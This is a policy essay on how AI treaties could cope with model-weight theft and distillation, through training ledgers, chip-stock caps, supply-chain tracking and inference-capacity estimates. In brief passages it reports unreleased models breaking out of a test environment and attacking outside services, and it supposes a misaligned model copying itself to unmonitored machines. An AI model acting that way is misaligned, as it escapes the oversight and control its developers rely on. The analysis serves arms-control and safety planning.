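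Allowing for such problems, Epoch AI thinks distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less, and says the evidence is patchy. It also expects developers will still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning to match the best models at reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a reduction in computation of up to about tenfold. Regulators could then treat a distilled model that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as if it had taken 10<sup>25</sup>, enough to require a licence under the treaty that A and B signed.

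They worry most that a developer can reuse existing models to build one that would have crossed a threshold if trained from scratch. They found that neither the EU's law nor the US executive order then in force made clear whether such reuse counted when the reused model was below the threshold.

An unreleased teacher makes the problem worse wherever legal duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. The company can keep a very large model for internal use and release only small students, each with a modest FLOP count. A treaty's record of training runs would include the teacher if its owner had trained it openly, but B stole its teacher and so has no training run to declare for it. B could distil the teacher into a model of its own design and accurately declare the student's small training run. The student's weights would also differ from those of A's model, so inspectors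 could not prove the theft by comparing files.

American companies and agencies say that large-scale distillation is already happening without break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. A later count, in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, put Alibaba's queries at 151 million.

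If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 29 million exchanges contain 29 billion tokens, about seven times as many as it took to distil R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on that many tokens would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the student's developer would have to report this run but could carry it out with approval.

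The three American agencies that accused six Chinese firms in September go further than Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company took from other models. A FLOP count would be misleading in the same way, because it would leave out computation that the American developers have already done. IFP explains that distillers save mainly on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation.

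The accusers have commercial or political interests, and outsiders can check little of what they allege. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but those two sources came out months after the first release of R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't show how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a Chinese industry researcher, dismissed Anthropic's charges as "technological hegemony anxiety" and called distillation a common technique. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and uses the word "illicit" for distilling a competitor's model in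 violation of the competitor's terms of service.

Even if the accusers exaggerate, a treaty that counts FLOP would need some way to deal with distillation, and existing law is little help. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked independent technical means to check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. The owner of the teacher model can at least close the accounts used to distill it, a remedy that the victim of a weight theft lacks.

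### What the ledger still does

A training ledger still gives inspectors some information about possible theft. It includes A's run, so they know that a model of that size exists and could be stolen. Under rules like the MIRI draft's, they might also have a copy of the model.

This gives them something to compare with B's behaviour. If B's cyber operations or public services suddenly reach a level that normally takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, and B has declared nothing close to that, inspectors have reason to investigate. If they obtain a sample of B's model, they can test it against A's. The evidence would often be ambiguous, since B could attribute the jump to better algorithms, distillation or a model with public weights. B could also use the model only in secret.

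Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that developers could train a model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, so that they would recognise it if a thief offered it to the public. This might not work on a new model distilled from the stolen one.

A record of the largest training runs also identifies models worth stealing, and under the MIRI draft both the United States and China would see it. If the inspectorate kept copies of finished models, thieves would have another place to steal them from. The draft requires the inspectorate to have robust security but leaves the details open.

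More importantly, a training-run cap limits which models exist to be stolen. If every state obeyed a ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no thief could steal a new model trained with more compute than that, however bad its owner's security. Under a ban that starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thief could get a model trained with up to a thousand times as much. A low, universal cap therefore holds up fairly well against theft if the aim is to keep the most dangerous models from existing, but not if the aim is to let one party have a model and keep it from another, as a licence does.

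The low cap doesn't remove the larger models that companies trained before the treaty, including those they never released. Better algorithms also keep raising the capability a thief can get from a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### How much a thief gains

The theft would matter less if B could soon download a model nearly as good. Banerjee makes this argument about the price a stolen model might sell for, reasoning that frontier weights add little if models with public weights are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee also expects a thief to learn few of the developer's methods from the weights.

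The gap is somewhat wider than a couple of months. IFP's estimate that China lags by about eight months also applies to open-weight models. In August 2026, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year. A thief who took Mythos in August would have gained about four months on that forecast.

A lead of a few months can still be a serious advantage in some fields. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyber operations double about every five months, which would make an eight-month lead a roughly threefold difference in ability. Even so, if a rival can lawfully get the same abilities within a year, a theft that doesn't appear in the ledger shortens the victim's lead by months rather than decades.

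This reasoning holds better without a treaty than with one. Open-weight models stay close behind partly because their developers keep training larger models and, in some cases, distilling the leading ones. If stopping distillation added the seven months that the American industry estimates, the American lead would grow to around 15 months. If a treaty also stopped most developers from training larger models, they might never match a licensed model or a large one trained before the treaty. Stolen weights would then be worth more, because waiting for open-weight models to catch up would no longer be an alternative.

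The argument also leaves out models that distillers cannot query because nobody outside the company can use them. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or a few chosen customers. A lag measured against released models therefore understates what a thief could gain from a company's internal systems. IFP reports an example of such systems from July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face.

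Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is worth stealing if it greatly speeds up AI research, and gives the hypothetical example of one that makes research five times faster. At that speed, B would cover eight months of ordinary progress in about seven weeks, provided it had enough chips for the experiments. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a misaligned system might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. Such a copy would not add an entry to the training ledger either. But the ledger would already include the original run, because developers must declare a model when they train it, whether or not they release it.

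## How a treaty limits a state's stock of AI chips

State B's theft of the model didn't change its record of training runs, but a cap on its chip stock doesn't depend on that record. The cap is the same whether B trained, bought or stole the model. Inspectors must find and count B's chips, but they don't need to determine what B is running on them.

### Ceilings, registries, production limits and cluster limits

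Treaty plans contain several rules about chips that are easy to confuse.

| Rule | What it restricts | What a state may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-stock cap | The total speed of the AI chips in a state | Divide its chips among as many or as few sites as it likes |
| Chip registry | Nothing by itself, since it only records where chips are and who holds them | Add any number of registered chips |
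| Production limit | The number of chips that factories make each year | Build up its stock year after year |
| Cluster limit | The speed of one connected group of chips | Own any number of separate groups |

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, combines a registry with a ban on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A state could keep adding chips inside those facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten found location registries in seven of the eight proposals they compared and production caps in two, but they list no cap on a state's total stock. The chip-stock cap is therefore the least developed of the four rules, and much of what follows assembles it from parts of other plans.

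A production limit eventually has a similar effect to a ceiling. If a state may acquire *P* new chips a year and each lasts *L* years, its stock levels off at *P* × *L*. For example, a state that acquires three million chips a year, each lasting five years, will have 15 million after five years, plus any older chips that still work.

A cluster limit does little against a thief who only wants to run a stolen model. Separate copies of a model can run without the fast links between chips that training needs, so B could spread them over hundreds of small groups of chips and lose little. With a registry, inspectors would at least know roughly how much computing power B has for the stolen model, though the registry wouldn't stop B from buying more.

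### The unit and the chips that count

Besides the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, the MIRI draft gives a second definition of an H100-equivalent, a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,840. This figure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length).

For an H100 at 16 bits, this is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, so the two definitions agree. They can differ for other chips. Suppose a chip matches the H100 at 16 bits but is three times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, performing 1,485 trillion steps per second. Its 8-bit score is 2 × 1,485 × 8 = 23,760, or 1.5 H100-equivalents, while the 16-bit definition counts it as one. A treaty would have to specify which figure applies, or chip designers would favour whichever kind of speed the limit didn't count.

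The number of operations a chip performs per second is also an incomplete measure, because AI needs fast memory too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think memory matters less. Their view is more convincing for training than for inference, which often has to wait for data to arrive from memory.

The treaty must define which chips count. Scher and colleagues include chips designed mainly for AI and any others that an owner could effectively repurpose for it. They see no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips, so they use the combined computing speed of a group of chips to decide what needs monitoring. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, are enough to require it.

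It is sensible to exempt small groups of chips from inspection, but a cap on a state's chip stock should still count them. Otherwise a state could hold 160,000 H100-equivalents in 10,000 groups of 16, and none would count toward the cap.

Phones and laptops are easier to leave out. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If the number of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would either limit their production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. These estimates are for training.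 Running a stolen model takes much less hardware, so exempting consumer devices is somewhat riskier after a theft than the estimates suggest.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A workable cap would therefore probably have to exempt the processors in drones and missiles and focus on data centres.

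### The opening declaration

Once the parties agree on the unit, each state declares its sites and the number and type of chips at each. The others compare this declaration with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and what inspectors find on site.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended rather than predicted in July 2026, begins with such a declaration by the United States and China. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that their owners could declare. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from building sizes and chipmakers' customer records.

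Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Inspectors need to know where chips are, as well as who owns them, to count them. However, Epoch AI was looking for large, visible facilities, and governments can demand records that researchers can't see.

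A state must also be able to find its own chips. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left China unable to say where all of its chips are. If so, even an honest Chinese declaration would be incomplete, and American negotiators would assume that China was hiding chips.

A state's incentive to lie about its stock depends on how the treaty sets the ceiling. If the treaty freezes each state at the level it declares, a state gains by declaring more chips than it has, because it can acquire the difference later. If the ceiling is fixed, a state that is over the limit gains by declaring too few. Inspectors can detect inflated declarations by asking to see every declared chip. Concealed chips are much harder to detect because a state can keep them in buildings that inspectors don't know about.

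Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration for this reason. They also argue that a treaty can't ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them, since the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The case for finding old chips is even stronger under a chip-stock cap. If the stock more than triples every year without a cap, the chips that existed at the start make up less than a tenth of it after two years. If a cap stops that growth, they remain a large part of the total for as long as they work.

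### Dividing the world's chips

*AI Compute Growth Simulator*, an online tool by ashioyajotham that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the world stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 20 million at the end of 2025, close to the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten give, and about 66 million at the end of 2026.

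Most of these chips are in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the country hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, and Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives it about the same share of AI supercomputer performance. The Chatham House paper also cites an estimate that the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together will provide perhaps 2% of the world's computing power in 2027. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that China has 1.12 million chips, or 5.5% of the total. The Institute for Progress's estimate of a tenfold American advantage would put China's share at about 7.5%.

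For a rough comparison, suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the United States has 15 million and China 1.5 million. Different ways of setting the ceilings then give very different results.

| Rule | US ceiling | Chinese ceiling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at China's present level | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | The US gives up 90% of its chips |
| Equal, at 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | The US gives up two-thirds, and China may more than triple its stock |
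| Freeze at present holdings | 15 million | 1.5 million | Neither may grow |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, US keeps its chips | 15 million | 9 million | China may grow sixfold |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, same combined total | 10.3 million | 6.2 million | The US gives up nearly a third, and China may grow about fourfold |

The choice between a freeze and equal ceilings matters a great deal after a theft. Under a freeze, if China stole an American model, it would have one-tenth as much computing power as the United States to use it with. Equal ceilings would still limit what China could do with the model, but the theft would leave the two countries level in both models and chips. The claim that a chip-stock cap withstands theft therefore depends partly on the ceilings being unequal.

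The victim prefers a freeze, but the weaker side has little apparent reason to sign one without getting something in return. In Plan A, the United States keeps an advantage in computing power but lets everyone see how its companies train their models. Kokotajlo considers this openness a serious concession to China, though he has no firm view on the exact terms. He thinks China would be more likely to accept once its leaders decided they weren't going to catch up. He suspects they now believe their position will improve with time.

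It would be just as hard to persuade Washington to accept equal ceilings. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion this year on computing clusters. If the US government agreed to a ceiling at China's level, it would be asking them to switch off or destroy most of what they have built.

Other measures don't offer an obvious compromise. A per-person ceiling would allow China about four times as many chips as the United States, because its population is about four times as large. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan on the forum LessWrong, discusses the same difficulty with robots, where China has the lead. The reviewer expects the United States to object to a cap based on existing numbers, and finds no natural point of agreement. With chips, China would object to such a cap. A treaty that covered both chips and robots could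 perhaps trade one concession for the other.

Smaller countries would need ceilings too, or the large powers could move chips into them. Alexander says Plan A would give middle powers a share of computing power in return for joining. The project forecasts that, if governments adopt the plan, about ten AI companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power in 2035.

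### From factory to data centre

After the initial count, inspectors have to keep the total up to date. They can't be sure they will find every old chip, but new chips come from a small number of factories, and inspectors can track them from there.

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and very few companies can do any one of them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative at a comparable scale. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on silicon.

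The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, includes a draft treaty with notes on monitoring this supply chain. The notes recommend starting with memory production and processor fabrication, then following the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. These plants also make other products, such as smartphone chips, but an inspector can easily recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices.

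Under a chip-stock cap, each new chip would be registered at the factory, which could ship it only if the buyer had room for it under the national cap. An inspector at the data centre would confirm that it had arrived. Koopmanschap and Barten add two safeguards from existing proposals: a presumption against transfers to anyone outside the monitoring system, and a halt to production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They expect this to work at present because, in the worst case, governments could stop all production.

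Alexander compares the paperwork to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are and to send chips to an outside laboratory that confirms their performance. Those rules govern trade and do not cap chip stocks, but a treaty could use much of the same information.

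Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

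Inspectors could also build some controls into the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, describes two approaches, controlling the movement of AI hardware and modifying its design. A cap on chip stocks can begin with controls on movement alone, which helps while the modified chips are still in development.

### China's own factories

China has its own supply chain, which weakens the argument from concentration. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC makes them. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML's EUV machines to be exported to China, so SMIC uses older machines and more manufacturing steps.

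The quantities still seem small relative to the world total. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each is roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100, so the plan equals about half a million H100-equivalents. If the world stock grows 3.3-fold in 2026, it will gain about 46 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's planned output of this chip would be about 1% of that gain. Actual production may differ from the plan, and Huawei makes other chips, but even several times that output would add little to the world total.

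They would matter more for China's own ceiling. Half a million H100-equivalents a year is about a third of the 1.5 million that China would have under the freeze in the example. At that rate, China could replace its whole permitted stock every three years without buying chips abroad, so foreign suppliers could not enforce the cap by refusing to sell. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's plants, as they would to TSMC's, and China would have to agree.

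The gap in computing power may widen before it narrows. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two of Plan A's authors discussed its growth and China's lack of EUV machines. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander says the Chinese expect to need about ten years to catch up. A treaty that opened trade in chipmaking equipment could remove this obstacle too early. The draft on the book's website therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for equipment sales. Chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, but a state that joined the treaty, built factories and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years.

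### Replacement and rented chips

Because chips wear out, a cap needs a rule for replacing them. The simplest rule lets a state install one H100-equivalent for each one it removes. Two new chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, would replace five H100s. Under a cap of 15 million H100-equivalents, a state whose chips last five years would replace about 3 million H100-equivalents a year, and inspectors would have to match every arrival with a removal.

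They would also have to see the old chips destroyed. A chip removed from the registry because its owner calls it worn out may still work, and a stolen model doesn't need the latest hardware.

A state that replaces old chips with newer ones of the same total speed can still do more with them over time. Newer chips may use less electricity and have more memory, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. A fixed ceiling on total speed would therefore become less restrictive unless the parties lowered it, much as a fixed limit on training runs does.

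A company can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet, which raises the question of whose ceiling they count against. If the treaty counts only chips on a state's territory, B can stay within its ceiling and rent more chips abroad. The world's total computing power doesn't rise, because the rented chips count against the host's ceiling, but B has more of it than its own ceiling was meant to allow.

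The parties could count rented chips against the customer's state. The host would have to identify its customers, including those behind shell companies, as banks already must in many countries. The notes on the book's website suggest that, if necessary, treaty members could refuse to rent chips to non-members. Renting is also risky for a thief, who has to load the stolen weights onto someone else's machines. The host might recognise the weights, and can switch off the machines.

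Plan A deliberately puts chips abroad. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes a passage in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each power can seize the other's sites, but the owners would destroy their chips before that happened. A count based only on territory would rank Mongolia and Canada among the leading AI powers, so a plan like this has to count chips by who controls them.

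### Plan A's tradable allowances

Plan A, a scenario in which participating countries agree to let robot and computing production grow by at most a factor of four a year, contains the most specific published ceiling. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the resulting US limits for 2032 as 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

The system is a form of cap-and-trade, which governments already use for pollution. A government sets the total and issues permits that add up to it. A company needs permits for the chips it installs and can sell any spare permits. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits. Trading doesn't change the total, but it lets the chips go to whoever will pay most to use them, so officials don't have to decide which companies deserve them.

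In the scenario, a permit to build one robot costs about $200,000, and the government distributes the revenue to its citizens as a dividend. The reviewer on LessWrong expects a higher price and thinks the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Kokotajlo says the caps aren't one of Plan A's core principles. Governments in the scenario adopt them because they fear disruption from the economy's rapid growth, which they aim to limit to about one doubling a year.

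Such a ceiling would do little to prevent a thief from running a model that exists today. Five billion H100-equivalents is about 75 times the world's stock at the end of 2026, if present growth continues, and a limit that quadruples every year grows about a thousandfold in five years. The ceiling could still preserve a difference between countries if their limits grew at the same rate.

Plan A protects weights in another way. It publishes training methods, so there is little reason to steal them, but it advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, partly because a secret project could use those weights. Computing power would then be one of the main remaining differences between the leading countries, and the project has its own reasons for letting that power grow.

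Governments would also have to decide whether companies could sell permits across borders. If American companies could sell their permits to Chinese ones, trading would gradually undo the ratio the two governments had agreed on. A treaty meant to work even if model weights are stolen would probably allow trading only within each country, or require both governments to approve a sale. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market in AI computation that would reward efficiency, with the aim of helping academics and smaller companies and reducing environmental harm. That proposal doesn't have this problem because it isn't meant to protect a military balance.

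### Limits on holdings and limits on tests

Older arms treaties show that rival powers can agree on numerical limits, even unequal ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Scher and colleagues note that the powers had to scrap dozens of ships. The powers could normally replace a ship only when it was 20 years old, and had to tell one another when they began building its replacement.

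The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The powers soon competed in ships that the treaty restricted less, such as cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many of that size. Chip designers could similarly make products that fall just outside the definition of an AI chip. The treaty's ratio of battleship tonnage lasted only as long as Japan tolerated it. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

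START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at more than 4,000 warheads each. For most types of missile, the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile so that inspectors didn't have to open every one to count, just as a chip-stock cap would assign a rated speed to each chip. Each side also posted inspectors at the gates of a missile factory on the other's territory, which is a useful model for monitoring chip plants.

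Equal ceilings suited two arsenals that were already about equal, but the United States is far ahead in AI chips. Its lead is wider than the one Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and later resented. Alexander also sees a warning in START and its successor, New START, which together lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

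The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of nuclear tests but not the number of warheads the United States and the Soviet Union could have. The two governments disagreed for years about how to measure explosions from a distance, and the treaty came into force only in 1990.

A limit on nuclear tests has the same weakness against theft as a limit on training runs, because someone who steals a proven design may not need to test it. A state can sometimes skip the test even when the design is original. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that type. Pakistan held no full nuclear test until May 1998, probably more than ten years after it was able to build a bomb. During those years, inspectors could have learned a great deal about its weapons by counting its enriched uranium, but nothing from a record of its tests.

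### Two stolen designs

Nuclear history also shows how long a thief can take when materials are scarce.

| Stolen plans | Theft | Result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plutonium bomb, for the Soviet Union | June 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | About 4 years |
| European centrifuges, for Pakistan | 1974–75 | First enriched uranium, April 1978 | About 3 years |
| The same centrifuges | 1974–75 | Weapons-grade uranium, early 1980s | Roughly 7 years or more |

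Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But to make the plutonium, the Soviet Union first had to find enough uranium, build a large reactor and learn to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The reactor started in June 1948, three years after the theft. It took about another year to get enough plutonium for one bomb, which the Soviet Union tested within months.

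Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from obtaining the material and building the industry to make it. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later recalled an estimate that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year. The United States, which had to invent the bomb, took only about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test. Soviet designers also spent part of those four years checking the stolen plans and testing explosives, so the wait for plutonium doesn't explain the whole delay. But they could do that work while they waited for the plutonium.

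Scarcity continued to matter after the first test. By later estimates, the Soviet Union had about five bombs at the end of 1950 and the United States about 300.

Abdul Qadeer Khan instead stole plans for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which he saw while working for a Dutch contractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. His main difficulties were getting parts and learning to run the machines, rather than getting uranium ore. He needed special steel, precise bearings and electronic equipment to drive the centrifuges, much of which Pakistan bought from European companies, and his engineers had to learn to keep thousands of centrifuges spinning at very high speed. Shortages of parts and skill both contributed to the delay, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

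Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Iran obtained plans in 1987 and announced its first low-enriched uranium from Natanz in 2006. Libya bought plans and parts but gave up its programme in 2003, before enriching any uranium. Having the plans evidently didn't determine how fast a country could use them.

These cases support the idea that a limit on something scarce can restrain a thief, but the delay would be shorter for stolen weights. Fuchs and Khan stole instructions for making things. Stolen weights are a finished product, more like a stolen bomb than the plans for one, except that they can be copied and reused. B doesn't have to build a reactor or master a new kind of machine. It also already has some working chips, because the treaty's ceiling is above zero. The Soviet Union had almost no plutonium in June 1945, whereas B could load the model onto those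 chips on the day of the theft.

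## How many copies of a stolen model a capped stock of chips can run

The memory on each of B's chips determines how many chips B needs to hold the stolen model, and the chips' speed determines how much text the model can produce.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, or individual weights. Like many large models, it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 100 billion. Each parameter takes up one byte (8 bits), and B's chips are H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

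### The smallest group of chips

A trillion one-byte parameters take up 1,000 GB. Each token uses only a tenth of them, but B has to keep them all in memory because the next token may need a different tenth. At 80 GB per chip, 1,000 GB would fill 12.5 chips, so B needs at least 13.

Thirteen chips leave 40 GB free for the model's working memory, where it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text for every new token. How much text fits in 40 GB depends on the model's design. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its September model needs 890 bytes of fast memory per token. At that rate, 40 GB holds about 45 million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much memory per token, so 40 GB would have held about 100,000 tokens, roughly one novel. In practice B would probably use 16 chips, because H100 servers usually contain eight chips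 each.

These sizes are realistic for 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April with public weights, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Many of its weights are stored in 4 bits instead of 8, so the model takes up only about 960 GB, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. That would fill the memory of 12 H100s, so this model also needs at least 13. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, and a stolen one could be much larger.

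### Tokens per second

Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The example model therefore needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. An H100 is rated at 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, but inference often has to wait for memory. If B gets 10% of the rated speed, each chip produces

0.1 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) / (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 500 tokens per second,

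or about 43 million a day.

Reading a model's weights from memory is slow, so operators read them once and apply them to dozens of tasks at the same time. A "copy" of the model, meaning the model working on one task, therefore doesn't need 13 chips of its own. If each copy writes 25 tokens per second, which is faster than most people can read, one chip supports 20 copies.

| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Sets of weights, at 16 chips each | Copies working at once | Tokens per day |
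|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 320 | 690 million |
| 10,000 | 625 | 200,000 | 430 billion |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 2 million | 4.3 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 20 million | 43 trillion |

B can speed up each copy by running fewer of them, but the number of copies falls by a much larger factor than the speed rises. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. At that rate, making copies ten times as fast would leave B able to run only about 1/300 as many.

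### Measured speeds

The 10% assumption is the weakest part of this estimate because real systems vary a lot. The next table compares it with three measurements from 2026. The first comes from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison*, and the other two are industry benchmark results listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*. The last column shows what the example model would produce if it used the same share of the chips' rated 16-bit speed as each measured system.

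| Model and chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Share of rated speed | Example model, tokens per second per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H200 | 26 | 311 | 3% | 150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | About 67 | 3,612 | 11% | 530 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on B200 | About 12.5 | 7,015 | 23% | 1,100 |

The estimate of 500 is therefore about right for NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks, but roughly three times too high for a state with only older chips. H100s compute as fast as H200s but have less memory, so they would probably do a little worse.

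This difference is a problem for a treaty that counts H100-equivalents. Newer racks link 72 chips so closely that they can share one set of weights, which makes text generation much faster without adding much to the chips' rated speed. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured up to 100 times as much output from each GB300 as from an H100 when both had to serve every user at 116 tokens per second. A GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. Part of the gap came from running the GB300 at 4-bit precision and the H100 at 8-bit, but at equal precision the GB300 still produced up to 65 times as much. The advantage is much smaller at lower speeds per user, but two states with the same ceiling could still get very different amounts of use from the same stolen model. A treaty would do better to count memory speed and the links between chips as well.

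### From tokens to work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how many tokens AI agents need for tasks of different lengths. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million per hour of expert work, or 12 million for an eight-hour day.

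Longer tasks seem to need more tokens per hour of human work. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work and billions to do a week of it. If a five-day week takes one billion, each day takes 200 million.

| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Equivalent workers at 12 million tokens a day | Equivalent workers at 200 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 36,000 | 2,200 |
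| 100,000 | 360,000 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 million | 220,000 |

These figures are very rough and apply only to work the model can do. AISI has tested the relationship only for cyber and software tasks. The figures may also be several times too low, because AISI's budgets include the text an agent reads as well as what it writes. Agents read much more than they write, and they have already processed and stored much of what they read. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses, agents could in theory take about 99% of a typical input from storage. On this kind of work, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 5,534 tokens per second for an H200, nearly 18 times as many as in the chat test.

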